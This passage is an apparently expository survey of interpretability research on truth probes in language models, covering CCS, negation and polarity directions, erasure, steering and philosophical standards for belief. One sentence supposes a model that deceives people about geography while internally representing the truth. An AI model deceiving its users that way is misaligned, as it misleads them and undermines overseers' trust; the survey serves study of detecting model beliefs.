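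A classifier that ignored "not" would have scored 17 to 19 per cent on the negations, because it would have been wrong about the negated version of every fact it had got right. The actual scores were between that and chance, so the classifier was probably responding to several features, some of which changed with negation.

Next they added the scientific facts themselves to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They took this as a sign that the original probes had found a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data. But the training data also contained about 16,000 statements without "not", so only about one in thirty was negated, and a classifier could do well on that mixture even if it made little use of negation.

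CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on simple statements paired with their negations, and its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for statements with it. The last row of the table shows the small loss that a pair with those outputs would have. The actual loss, averaged over all the pairs, was 0.009, which is still very low.

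The probe had learned to detect negation. A perfect negation detector would output 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it. The outputs for a statement and its negation would then add up to 1, and one of them would be 0, so both losses would be exactly zero. But the detector would be useless as a guide to truth. It would call "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" both true and their negations both false, so it would be right only half the time.

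Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the subtraction as removing the direction that separates the two forms of wording, because a probe using that direction would also satisfy the losses. This reasoning is correct but limited for a linear probe. After the subtraction, both groups of activations average zero, so *w*·*h* + *b* averages *b* for both. The probe therefore can't put nearly all of one group close to 1 and nearly all of the other close to 0.

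But the outputs of 0.968 and 0.035 came from a small neural network, which can use differences other than the average. Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods and got similarly poor accuracy, and some of their probes tracked other features unrelated to truth. At layer 52, for example, the network wasn't detecting negation in this way, and its accuracy was still 50 per cent.

### Truth and polarity

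Marks and Tegmark thought that earlier classifiers had picked up features such as close association. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, whether they appear in the true statement "Beijing is in China" or the false statement "Beijing is not in China". In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the corresponding direction for negated statements. The two directions were opposite in early layers, became perpendicular in later layers, and then lined up. They also found that probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites.

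Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained these failures with two directions instead of one. The general truth direction, *t*_G, separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, *t*_P, true affirmative statements lie on one side and true negated statements on the other.

In simplified form, a true affirmative statement moves the activation by *t*_G + *t*_P, and a true negated statement moves it by *t*_G − *t*_P. False statements move it the other way. Subtracting the averages for affirmative statements alone therefore gives 2(*t*_G + *t*_P), which mixes the two directions. How well this probe separates negated statements depends on the product

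(*t*_G + *t*_P)·(*t*_G − *t*_P) = ‖*t*_G‖² − ‖*t*_P‖².

If *t*_P is longer than *t*_G, the product is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If they are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and if *t*_G is longer, it works. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training data, *t*_P cancels and the subtraction gives 2*t*_G. If only one statement in thirty were negated, most of *t*_P would remain.

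The product also explains why Marks and Tegmark's directions shifted from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions at all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassified almost all the negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions.

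This doesn't fully explain the failures on LLaMA 30B. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers, where truth should already have separated from polarity if that model followed the same pattern. The model's age could be part of the reason, as could the statements, which Marks and Tegmark thought were confusing. Later probes trained on balanced data can handle simple negation, so the 2023 results no longer count against truth probes in general.

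### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also gave two arguments that don't depend on any one experiment. The first is that if every true statement in the training data is also commonly believed, "true" and "true and commonly believed" assign the same labels, so a probe that detected either would get the same score. They list other properties that could fit the labels equally well, such as "true and easy to verify online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community".

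Better data can rule out some of these alternatives. A true statement about the population of a small town, for example, would separate truth from common belief, because hardly anyone has an opinion about it. But whoever writes the labels has to know the answers, so "true and known to the people who made the dataset" will always fit. When labels are wrong, another property can fit them better than truth does. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts label as true the common but mistaken belief that humans have five senses, so a probe for common belief would be scored as correct on that statement.

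Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because their statements were simple and uncontroversial, they cannot distinguish truth from being commonly believed or verifiable. But their results do make some other explanations unlikely. If a probe trained on comparisons between numbers works on Spanish vocabulary, it probably isn't detecting the style or subject of the training statements. It could still be detecting common belief, since people who know Spanish agree about what "carne" means just as they agree that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four.

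The argument also doesn't show how likely a probe is to find the wrong property. Any classifier trained on finitely many examples has the same problem, and many classifiers work well anyway. A probe can detect "true and commonly believed" only if that combination is easy to read from the activations. Whether it is depends on the particular model and can't be determined from labels on uncontroversial statements.

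### Coherence without truth

The other argument concerns methods that replace labels with logic. Let *x* be a statement and let *C* be any further condition, such as that *x* is commonly believed. The opposite of "*x* and *C*" is "not-*x* or not-*C*", so their probabilities must add up to 1:

P(*x* and *C*) + P(not-*x* or not-*C*) = 1

If the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed is 0.7, a probe could output 0.7 for the statement and 0.3 for its negation. The consistency loss would be zero even though the probe would not be tracking truth alone. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that no test of coherence can isolate truth.

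In the equation, however, the probe judges a statement by one property and its negation by the opposite property. A probe that applied "true and commonly believed" to both would output about 0 for both the claim that the Seine contains an even number of fish and its negation, so the consistency loss would be about 1. A probe might still judge the two by opposite properties, since activations carry information about whether a statement contains "not". But including obscure statements like this one in the training data would at least raise the loss for a probe that applies the same property to both.

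The consistent but mistaken biology textbook supports their conclusion without this difficulty. Let *C* be the claim that everything in the textbook is correct. As long as *C* has some chance of being true, P(*x* given *C*) + P(not-*x* given *C*) = 1. These probabilities also obey all the other laws of probability, so more coherence tests would never rule them out. The same would hold for the opinions of any consistent character the model can imitate.

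Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any division of questions into two groups, such as those with an odd or an even number of letters. If *h* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, a probe that outputs *h* for "Yes" and 1 − *h* for "No" has a consistency loss of [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because one of its outputs is always 0. The paper also shows that reversing any CCS probe's answers to any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence loss treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

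These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this with experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, where the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data fell to 50 per cent on the reviews. The two standard methods mostly detected which word had been added, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with perfect accuracy.

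In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it left out her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The two standard methods mostly still gave the correct answer.

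In the version that states Alice's opinion, the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, so Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a representation of her beliefs. They still expect the difficulty to affect later methods, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. In all their experiments, a probe trained with labels worked well, so the activations contained information about the correct answer. Without labels, nothing ensured that training would find this information rather than some more prominent feature.

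### Recalling facts and working things out

Researchers have since studied how much a model must do to judge a statement. Poulis and colleagues used nine sets of statements about cities and arithmetic. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards for simple statements about where cities are, but a truth direction for arithmetic appeared much later in the network. One layer's results for one kind of statement can therefore be misleading about another kind.

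At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", although judging these requires only more facts of the same kind and some counting. A probe trained on these five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, while one trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57. The two-city version requires no real counting, since "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true exactly when both cities are in France.

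The pattern was similar in arithmetic, where probes did well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and got worse with each additional operation. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model can recall the relevant facts, and fail when it has to compute and keep track of intermediate results.

According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions generalised well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to difficult question-answering tests. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) corrupted the wording of statements and found that truth probes were more fragile than earlier work had suggested. However, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised better than probes trained on one.

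A probe may also fail because the model hasn't evaluated whether the statement is true. Burns and colleagues warned that their method works only if the model actively evaluates what it reads. A model that reads "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" may not check the sum unless asked. Poulis and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the truth direction they found with the question was almost perpendicular to the one they found without it. The question also helped probes trained on arithmetic to classify facts about cities. But even a probe trained and tested on sums with three operations reached only 0.59.

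The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results. The probes used only the last token's activation. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so for the sums with three operations, it is unclear whether the probe missed the model's judgement or the model never made one.

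## Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

A probe can miss a judgement the model has made, or give the right answer where the model has made none. Researchers train the probe to be accurate, and that training doesn't require the model to use the information the probe picks out.

Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a woman who earns money by forecasting share prices. Her only source is an uncle who is reliably wrong about whether a share will rise or fall, so she reverses everything he tells her. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he buys shares based on his own forecasts instead.

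The amount of information in his tips doesn't reveal the reversal, because tips that are wrong 90 per cent of the time carry exactly as much information as the same tips reversed. Researchers using CCS could easily make the niece's correction without realising it, because they choose which end of the direction means "true" by checking which choice scores higher.

A model may not use the information that can be decoded from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from 2026, warns that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. A model may also use an activation for something unrelated to the information in it. Yetman compares this to using a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sees a general problem with probing, which relies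 on how activations correlate with the world and not on what they do later in the system.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the distinction testable. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. Her examples include whether a model represents "waltzes" as a verb or a doctor as male. Levinstein and Herrmann apply the conditions to truth.

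Like Yetman, Harding measures information as mutual information, here *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*), where *Z* is whether the statement is true and *h* is the activation. A probe provides a lower bound on this quantity because its expected cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct label, can't be smaller than *H*(*Z*|*h*). With equal numbers of true and false statements, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.3 bits means the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. Truth directions clearly meet the information condition for simple statements.

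*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the information a model could use. The information in an activation limits what later layers can get from it, but a probe may miss some of that information, so a low probe score doesn't show that the model has nothing to use.

To test for use, researchers have to change the activation so that it loses its information about truth and keeps everything else. They don't know how the later layers read the activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention *a* removes the information if every accurate and plausible probe *g* becomes less certain:

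*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

For "Paris is in France", a probe's output might drop from 0.95 to 0.5, which raises its uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The outputs of probes for other properties, such as the statement's topic, should barely change. If the model then performs worse in the expected way, it was using the information.

The output has to change "in the expected way" because an intervention can also affect it by altering something other than the information being tested. In Harding's example, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If it gives each 50 per cent after the intervention, it has lost the information that the subject is singular. If it gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, it may perform worse, but its output still reflects a singular subject. Similarly, a model that has lost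 its information about truth should no longer favour "yes" or "no" when asked whether Paris is in France. If it starts answering in Italian, the intervention has probably changed something else.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers move the activation towards the correct label and check whether the model's output improves. Suppose a model accepts the myth about the Great Wall, and a probe gives only a 10 per cent probability that the statement is false. Researchers push the activation until the probe gives 90 per cent, which reduces the divergence between the probe's output and the correct label from 3.32 bits to 0.15. If the model now calls the statement false, the original activation probably misrepresented it. But the same thing would happen if the direction in which they pushed the activation represented what reliable sources assert, so the test doesn't establish whether that direction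 represents truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider this condition redundant for truth, because a state that represents truth values can always assign the wrong one. They see use as the harder condition to check. A wrong choice between "is" and "are" is clearly worse performance, but for a model that represents truth, what counts as worse depends on what the model is doing. A model that deceives people about geography needs to represent where Paris is as much as an honest model does, because otherwise it might tell the truth by accident.

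### Four kinds of test

Researchers use control tasks to check how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. They keep the same activations but replace the true and false labels with arbitrary ones. For example, they could toss a coin for each city, label every statement about that city with the result, and train a second probe to predict the labels of new statements about the same cities. They then compare its score with that of the original truth probe. If the truth probe scores 95 per cent and the coin probe 90, this type of probe can learn almost any labelling from these activations. If the coin probe scores only 55, truth is much easier to decode from the activations than arbitrary labels are.

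Comparing a probe's scores on the real task and a control task is useful because, as Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, a probe's performance depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. But a control task doesn't change what the model computes, so even a large gap between the scores doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Erasure does change the computation. To erase a truth direction θ, researchers replace the activation *x*, measured from the overall average, with

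*x* − (θ·*x*/‖θ‖²)θ

In the earlier two-number example, θ was (2, 0) and *x* was (0.5, 3). Erasure changes *x* to (0, 3), and the probe's output falls from 0.73 to 0.5. Other directions may still separate true statements from false ones, so researchers can train a new probe on the result, erase its direction as well, and repeat until no linear probe works. They then run the later layers and measure how the model's predictions change.

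*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) extends this method from erasing a distinction to editing an activation so that linear classifiers assign it to a chosen class. The distinction concerned relative clauses, such as "that the guards like" in "The visitor that the guards like is tired", where the verb has to agree with "visitor" and not with the nearer "guards". *Language Models as Models of Language* concludes from the effect of such edits on predictions that BERT, a language model from Google, uses information about where these clauses begin and end to choose verb forms.

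Erasure can be misleading whether or not the model's answers change. If they stay the same, the model may still be using information about truth that linear probes can't detect, or working the answer out again from the activations for "Paris" and "France". If they get worse, the erased directions may also have carried other information, such as how familiar the statement is. A useful comparison, which Harding discusses, is to erase the same number of random directions. If that makes the answers just as bad, the original result is weak evidence that the model uses information about truth.

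Researchers can also swap activations between inputs. For example, they run the model on "Paris is in France" and on "Paris is in Japan", copy the last word's activation from the second run into the first, and check whether the model now outputs "false" for the first statement. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied both such swaps and probes to the same activations in a model doing a task about logical relations between sentences. They found the swaps far more discriminating, and they consider probes fundamentally unable to measure causal properties.

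An advantage of a swap is that the model really produces the copied activation. But copying all of it also copies the information that the last word was "Japan". The model might use that word to judge the statement again, which would change the answer even if no judgement of truth had been copied. To avoid this, researchers can copy only the activation's position along the truth direction. The result is a mixture of two activations, and the model may never produce anything like it on its own.

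### Pushing a statement towards "true"

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, steered the activations that seemed to encode the answer, and measured the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the model's next word.

In the two-number example, where the overall average was (2, 1), suppose a false statement has the activation (1.2, 0.5). The probe computes σ(−1.6), or 0.17. Adding θ once moves the activation to (3.2, 0.5), and the probe's output rises to σ(2.4), or 0.92. The output had to rise because θ is the probe's own direction. Testing whether the model uses this information requires checking whether the model's answer changes too.

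Suppose, for example, that the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False" averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If the push raises the average for false statements to +0.3, it has moved that average (0.3 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6), or 75 per cent, of the way to the average for true statements. A push in the opposite direction should lower the average for true statements by a similar amount.

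A change like this could also occur just because the altered activation is abnormal. Adding θ ten times would move the statement to (21.2, 0.5), far from any activation that a real statement produces, and the model may respond unpredictably. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compare directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This equalizes the disturbance on ordinary text, but not necessarily on the task itself.

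Their experiments also show why researchers need to try random directions. Pushing three models towards "unknown" on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently raised the share they declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The chosen direction clearly had a larger effect, but almost any push could change an uncertain answer.

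Pushing the model's activations along a direction might also make the word "True" more likely without affecting how the model assesses the statement. Researchers can check this by asking "Is this statement false?" and having the model answer "Yes" or "No". If the push makes the model treat the statement as true, the model should answer "No". This check doesn't rule out the possibility that the push makes the statement seem more familiar or more widely accepted, and that the model bases its answer on that.

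### Reading a direction and pushing along it

Researchers often use the direction they found with a probe for steering as well. According to Sadeghi and Becker, earlier comparisons, including one by Marks and Tegmark, found that the difference between the averages can steer better than a trained probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two kinds:

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ

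Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is large, *w*_λ points in almost the same direction as Δμ. When λ is small, the formula adjusts the direction to cancel variation that makes the classes harder to separate.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and for sentiment, they used positive and negative reviews. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was. The best probing directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. But when used for steering, the best probing direction for truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as Δμ did.

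Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model showed the same separation in 59 of 60 combinations. For sentiment, however, the best probe already steered about as well as Δμ. The study used directions calculated from a formula, so its results may not apply to every trained probe.

A defender of truth directions can accept these results, because the best way to read a quantity is often not the best way to change it. For example, suppose the first number in an activation combines truth with topic, while the second contains only topic. The first number is on average 2 higher for true statements, so Δμ is (2, 0). If topic has a variance of 4 and the first number also includes noise with a variance of 1, the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σ⁻¹Δμ is (2, −2).

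The best probe therefore subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of topic. If the variation is normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.74 for Δμ. But steering along the probe's direction, (2, −2), would change topic as well as truth, while steering along Δμ changes only the part of the first number that differs between true and false statements. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the ideal probe's direction by the overall covariance of the activations recovers Δμ. The two directions can therefore come from a single representation of truth.

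This answer is a problem for anyone who treats a probe's direction as the representation itself. If the direction partly serves to cancel other features, a weak steering effect along it doesn't show that the model makes no use of information about truth. Steering along Δμ is also hard to interpret. Its lower AUROC means that activations also vary along Δμ for reasons unrelated to the labels, so steering may change other features too. Harding's requirement that everything else stay the same applies to both directions.

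### Truth or the likeliest answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a more direct challenge in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that directions which seem to represent correctness, safety or bias instead track the probability the model assigns to each answer. Many continuations can give the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" for a question about the capital of France. The paper calls the set of all such continuations an answer basin, and its total probability the basin's mass. Since a good model usually assigns most of the probability to correct answers, a probe for correctness could succeed by detecting mass.

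They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. In most experiments they estimated the masses from the models' preferences among fixed options. They also found that, before a model answers, a probe can partly predict how concentrated the model's probability is on a few answers. Given two questions, the probes identified the one with the more concentrated answers 63 to 78 per cent of the time.

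To separate correctness from probability, one experiment trained some probes on pairs where the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability than a wrong one, and others on pairs where the wrong answer was much more probable. The labels marked the correct answer in both cases. On new questions, the first group chose the correct answer more often than a method based on the average log-probability of the answer's words, and the second group chose it less often. Both results held in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets.

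The researchers also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target. On a set of school science questions, these probes identified the correct answer 70 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for the log-probability method. Because their training pairs contained no correct answers, the probes must have learned something other than the difference between correct and wrong answers.

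A defender can reply that the probability of an answer may reflect what the model believes. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France and answers sincerely, "Paris" should be its most probable answer. The pairs in which a wrong answer is more probable are then mostly cases where the model is mistaken. A probe trained on those pairs to pick the less probable answer learns to reverse the model's judgement, so it should do badly on questions where the model is right, which fits the result. The probes trained on wrong answers could likewise have learned which of two answers the model finds more plausible.

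The steering result is harder for the defender to explain. Yu and colleagues steered the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model along a direction that pointed from wrong answers to correct ones. Steering favoured whichever answer was already more probable, whether it was correct or wrong. If the direction marked answers as correct, steering should have helped the model in both cases. A direction that increased the model's confidence in its existing judgement would produce this pattern. The result comes from one small model and two datasets, on bias and safety, so it doesn't show that the directions found for simple facts behave the same way.

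Marks and Tegmark's truth probes worked on negated statements even where false statements were the more likely text, which rules out the simplest version of the challenge. But Yu and colleagues are concerned with the probability that the model would give a statement as its answer to a question, which can differ widely from the probability of the statement's words.

To distinguish what a model believes from the answer it is most likely to give, researchers need cases where the model has a reason to give an answer it doesn't believe. If the prompt asks for a wrong capital of France, "Lyon" may become the most probable answer. A direction that represents truth should still put "Paris is the capital of France" at the true end, while one that represents the model's most likely answer should put "Lyon is the capital of France" there. The misleading prompts that Burns and colleagues used come closest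 to this test. They made one model's answers less accurate, while CCS remained accurate. The probe's output can therefore differ from the model's answer, but the experiment included no intervention, so it doesn't show whether the model used the information that the probe found.

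## When a representation plays the role of a belief

A model can use a representation that isn't a belief. In the novel where Paris belongs to Italy, the model's representation of Paris as Italian is only a supposition, but editing it might still stop the police in the story from speaking Italian. Something other than content and use must therefore distinguish beliefs from suppositions.

### Believing, supposing and attributing

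The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. It is a mistake to believe that Paris is in Italy but not to imagine it, even though both involve representing the same falsehood.

Researchers can't read a state's standard of correctness from the activation alone, so they have to infer it from how the model uses the state. One sign that the standard is truth is that evidence against the state's content tends to change the state. Someone who believes Paris is outside France changes her mind when she finds it on a map of France, but a novelist who has placed it outside France leaves her story as it is.

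A model also has to represent what other people believe without believing it. A capable model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" answers "blue" to a question about Anna's belief and "red" to a question about the cup. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) traced this to a slot that holds a colour and a router that selects whether the answer follows Anna's belief or reality. When they moved the slot's contents from a question about Anna's belief to one about reality, or the reverse, the output moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the transplanted colour, compared with a baseline of 3 per cent. They tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

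So the representation of "blue" doesn't seem to mark whether the cup is blue or Anna only thinks it is. This resembles Fodor's formula, in which a belief and a hope can share a representation and differ only in how the mind uses it. A probe that read the slot would find a colour, but it wouldn't show whether the model takes the cup to be that colour. The experiment used colours stated in the prompt, and facts that a model learned in training may work differently.

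### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and they think that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief. They want the representation to play the role of a belief inside the model and to be useful to the people studying the model, but the standards don't serve these two aims equally.

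Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. People attribute beliefs partly to explain success, as when they say a traveller caught her train because she knew the platform. A representation that correctly labels nearly all statements about well-known capitals as true or false could explain why a model answers questions about them well. If it mislabelled half of them and the model still answered well, something else would have to explain the answers.

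The choice of topics matters when identifying a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume this about quantum computing. Both the speaker and the model may still have many false beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it might be philosophically more appealing to ask whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence than whether they are accurate. Developers control that evidence, so they could fill the training text with falsehoods and give the model beliefs that were reasonable but wrong. But accuracy is easier to test, and true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. The accuracy standard therefore partly reflects what is convenient for researchers, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow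 that reasonableness may be a better standard for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a representation plays the role of a belief, because the classifiers that failed on statements containing "not" had scored over 80 per cent on statements without it. Researchers also can't check accuracy on many of the questions they most want to ask, such as whether humans have free will or whether most people benefit from multivitamins, because these have no settled answers to use as labels.

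Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. "A is to the left of B" and "B is to the right of A" should get the same reading, and "A is not to the left of B" the opposite one. The method must also work on combinations of statements. If a probe gives a probability of 0.95 to "Paris is in France" and 0.9 to "Proust was a French author", the laws of probability require it to give the two statements joined by "and" a probability between 0.85 and 0.9.

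This standard applies to both the model and the measurement. If a model's readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than seven" were very different, it would be hard to say what the model believed, and a probe whose output changed with the wording would be unreliable anyway. But false statements can also be coherent. A textbook can be full of errors and still be consistent, and a novel that puts Paris in Italy can also give the city Italian trains and taxes.

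Fiction also complicates the test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that in a text with several sentences, the expected probe reading for one sentence can depend on how the model interprets the others. A model that reads "Paris is in Italy" before a sentence about the Eiffel Tower might treat the first sentence as information or as a counterfactual premise. The paper therefore recommends judging probes on such texts mainly by coherence. It also notes that it is tempting to say a model believes whatever a probe labels true.

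Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects. A direction that separates true statements from false ones about cities, numbers and plants would meet this standard. A direction would fail if it worked only for numbers, or if it pointed toward true statements about numbers but false ones about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, which makes a representation useful "*for us*". With a uniform representation, researchers could read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. But a direction that detected the word "not" could be just as uniform, so uniformity alone doesn't identify beliefs either.

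The use criterion concerns the model's workings most directly. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's invented examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation as a belief. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation fails this test. In another example, the push makes the model treat 75 as smaller than 50, so it tells a customer who wants to save money to buy the 75-dollar record player "because it is cheaper".

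Models also use representations that aren't beliefs, such as a representation of whether a noun is plural. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude these by requiring the model to use the representation in a role appropriate for belief. That requirement is right, but it doesn't specify what that role is. They concede that nobody understands a model's overall algorithm well enough to test for the role comprehensively.

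Meeting all the standards does not guarantee that each state plays the role of a belief, because the standards apply to a whole way of representing truth and not to each state separately. Suppose a direction represents "true according to the text so far". On plain statements about cities and numbers, it would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it. But while the model was writing the novel, it would mark "Paris is in Italy" as true. To rule this out, researchers need to test the direction on stories and role play as well as on lists of facts.

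### Testing all four standards together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes. They probed the residual stream, where each token has a vector that every layer adds to, and the outputs of single attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head moves its own selection of information between tokens, so probing them separately can show more precisely where the information about truth is.

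Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging and concluded that language models can have attitudes such as belief under some standard philosophical accounts.

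Moderate coherence is a problem only if belief requires near-perfect consistency, which people don't have either. The result for uniformity is harder to interpret. Training a probe on diverse data might reveal a single direction that the model uses for every subject, or it might produce a compromise between separate directions. If the directions for cities and for numbers were at right angles, a probe halfway between them would be at 45 degrees to each. It would pick up 71 per cent of the gap between true and false statements on either subject, so it could look uniform even though the model represented the two subjects differently.

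Other evidence is less favourable. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods don't provide a reliable truth direction that transfers between settings, and that they sometimes do worse than asking the model. It also found that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, so a statement's distance from the true end of the direction may not show how strongly the model represents it as false.

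The paper's own method sorts statements into true, false and neither. The third category matters because a believer can have no opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this with statements such as "The Milky Way contains an even number of stars." A model has no way of knowing whether this is true, so a representation of its confidence shouldn't place the statement near certainly true or certainly false. A probe that must choose between true and false will give an answer anyway, and researchers could mistake that answer for a belief.

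### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes unless researchers also study its behaviour. They worry mainly about acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described in 1992. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a walker who thinks a bridge is probably open may still plan her route as if it were closed.

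Philosophers distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, from acceptances, which depend on what is at stake. But like beliefs, acceptances influence what a system does, cover many subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so a representation of what a model accepts could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Training a probe on a fixed list of true and false statements won't show the difference, because nothing in the list changes the stakes. It also won't show whether a model's beliefs differ from one context to another.

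Friedman and Duede propose starting with behaviour instead. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and suggest varying four things: its training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They borrow this approach from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish locate objects by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists first studied them using signals that covered the whole fish. By watching the fish catch prey, they learned that prey produce signals that cover only part of the fish. When they used signals like these in experiments, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

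Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of profiles described by graded attributes. A behavioural model fitted to these choices predicted further choices well. This suggests that the choices follow a systematic pattern, even if the reasons a language model gives for them are imitations.

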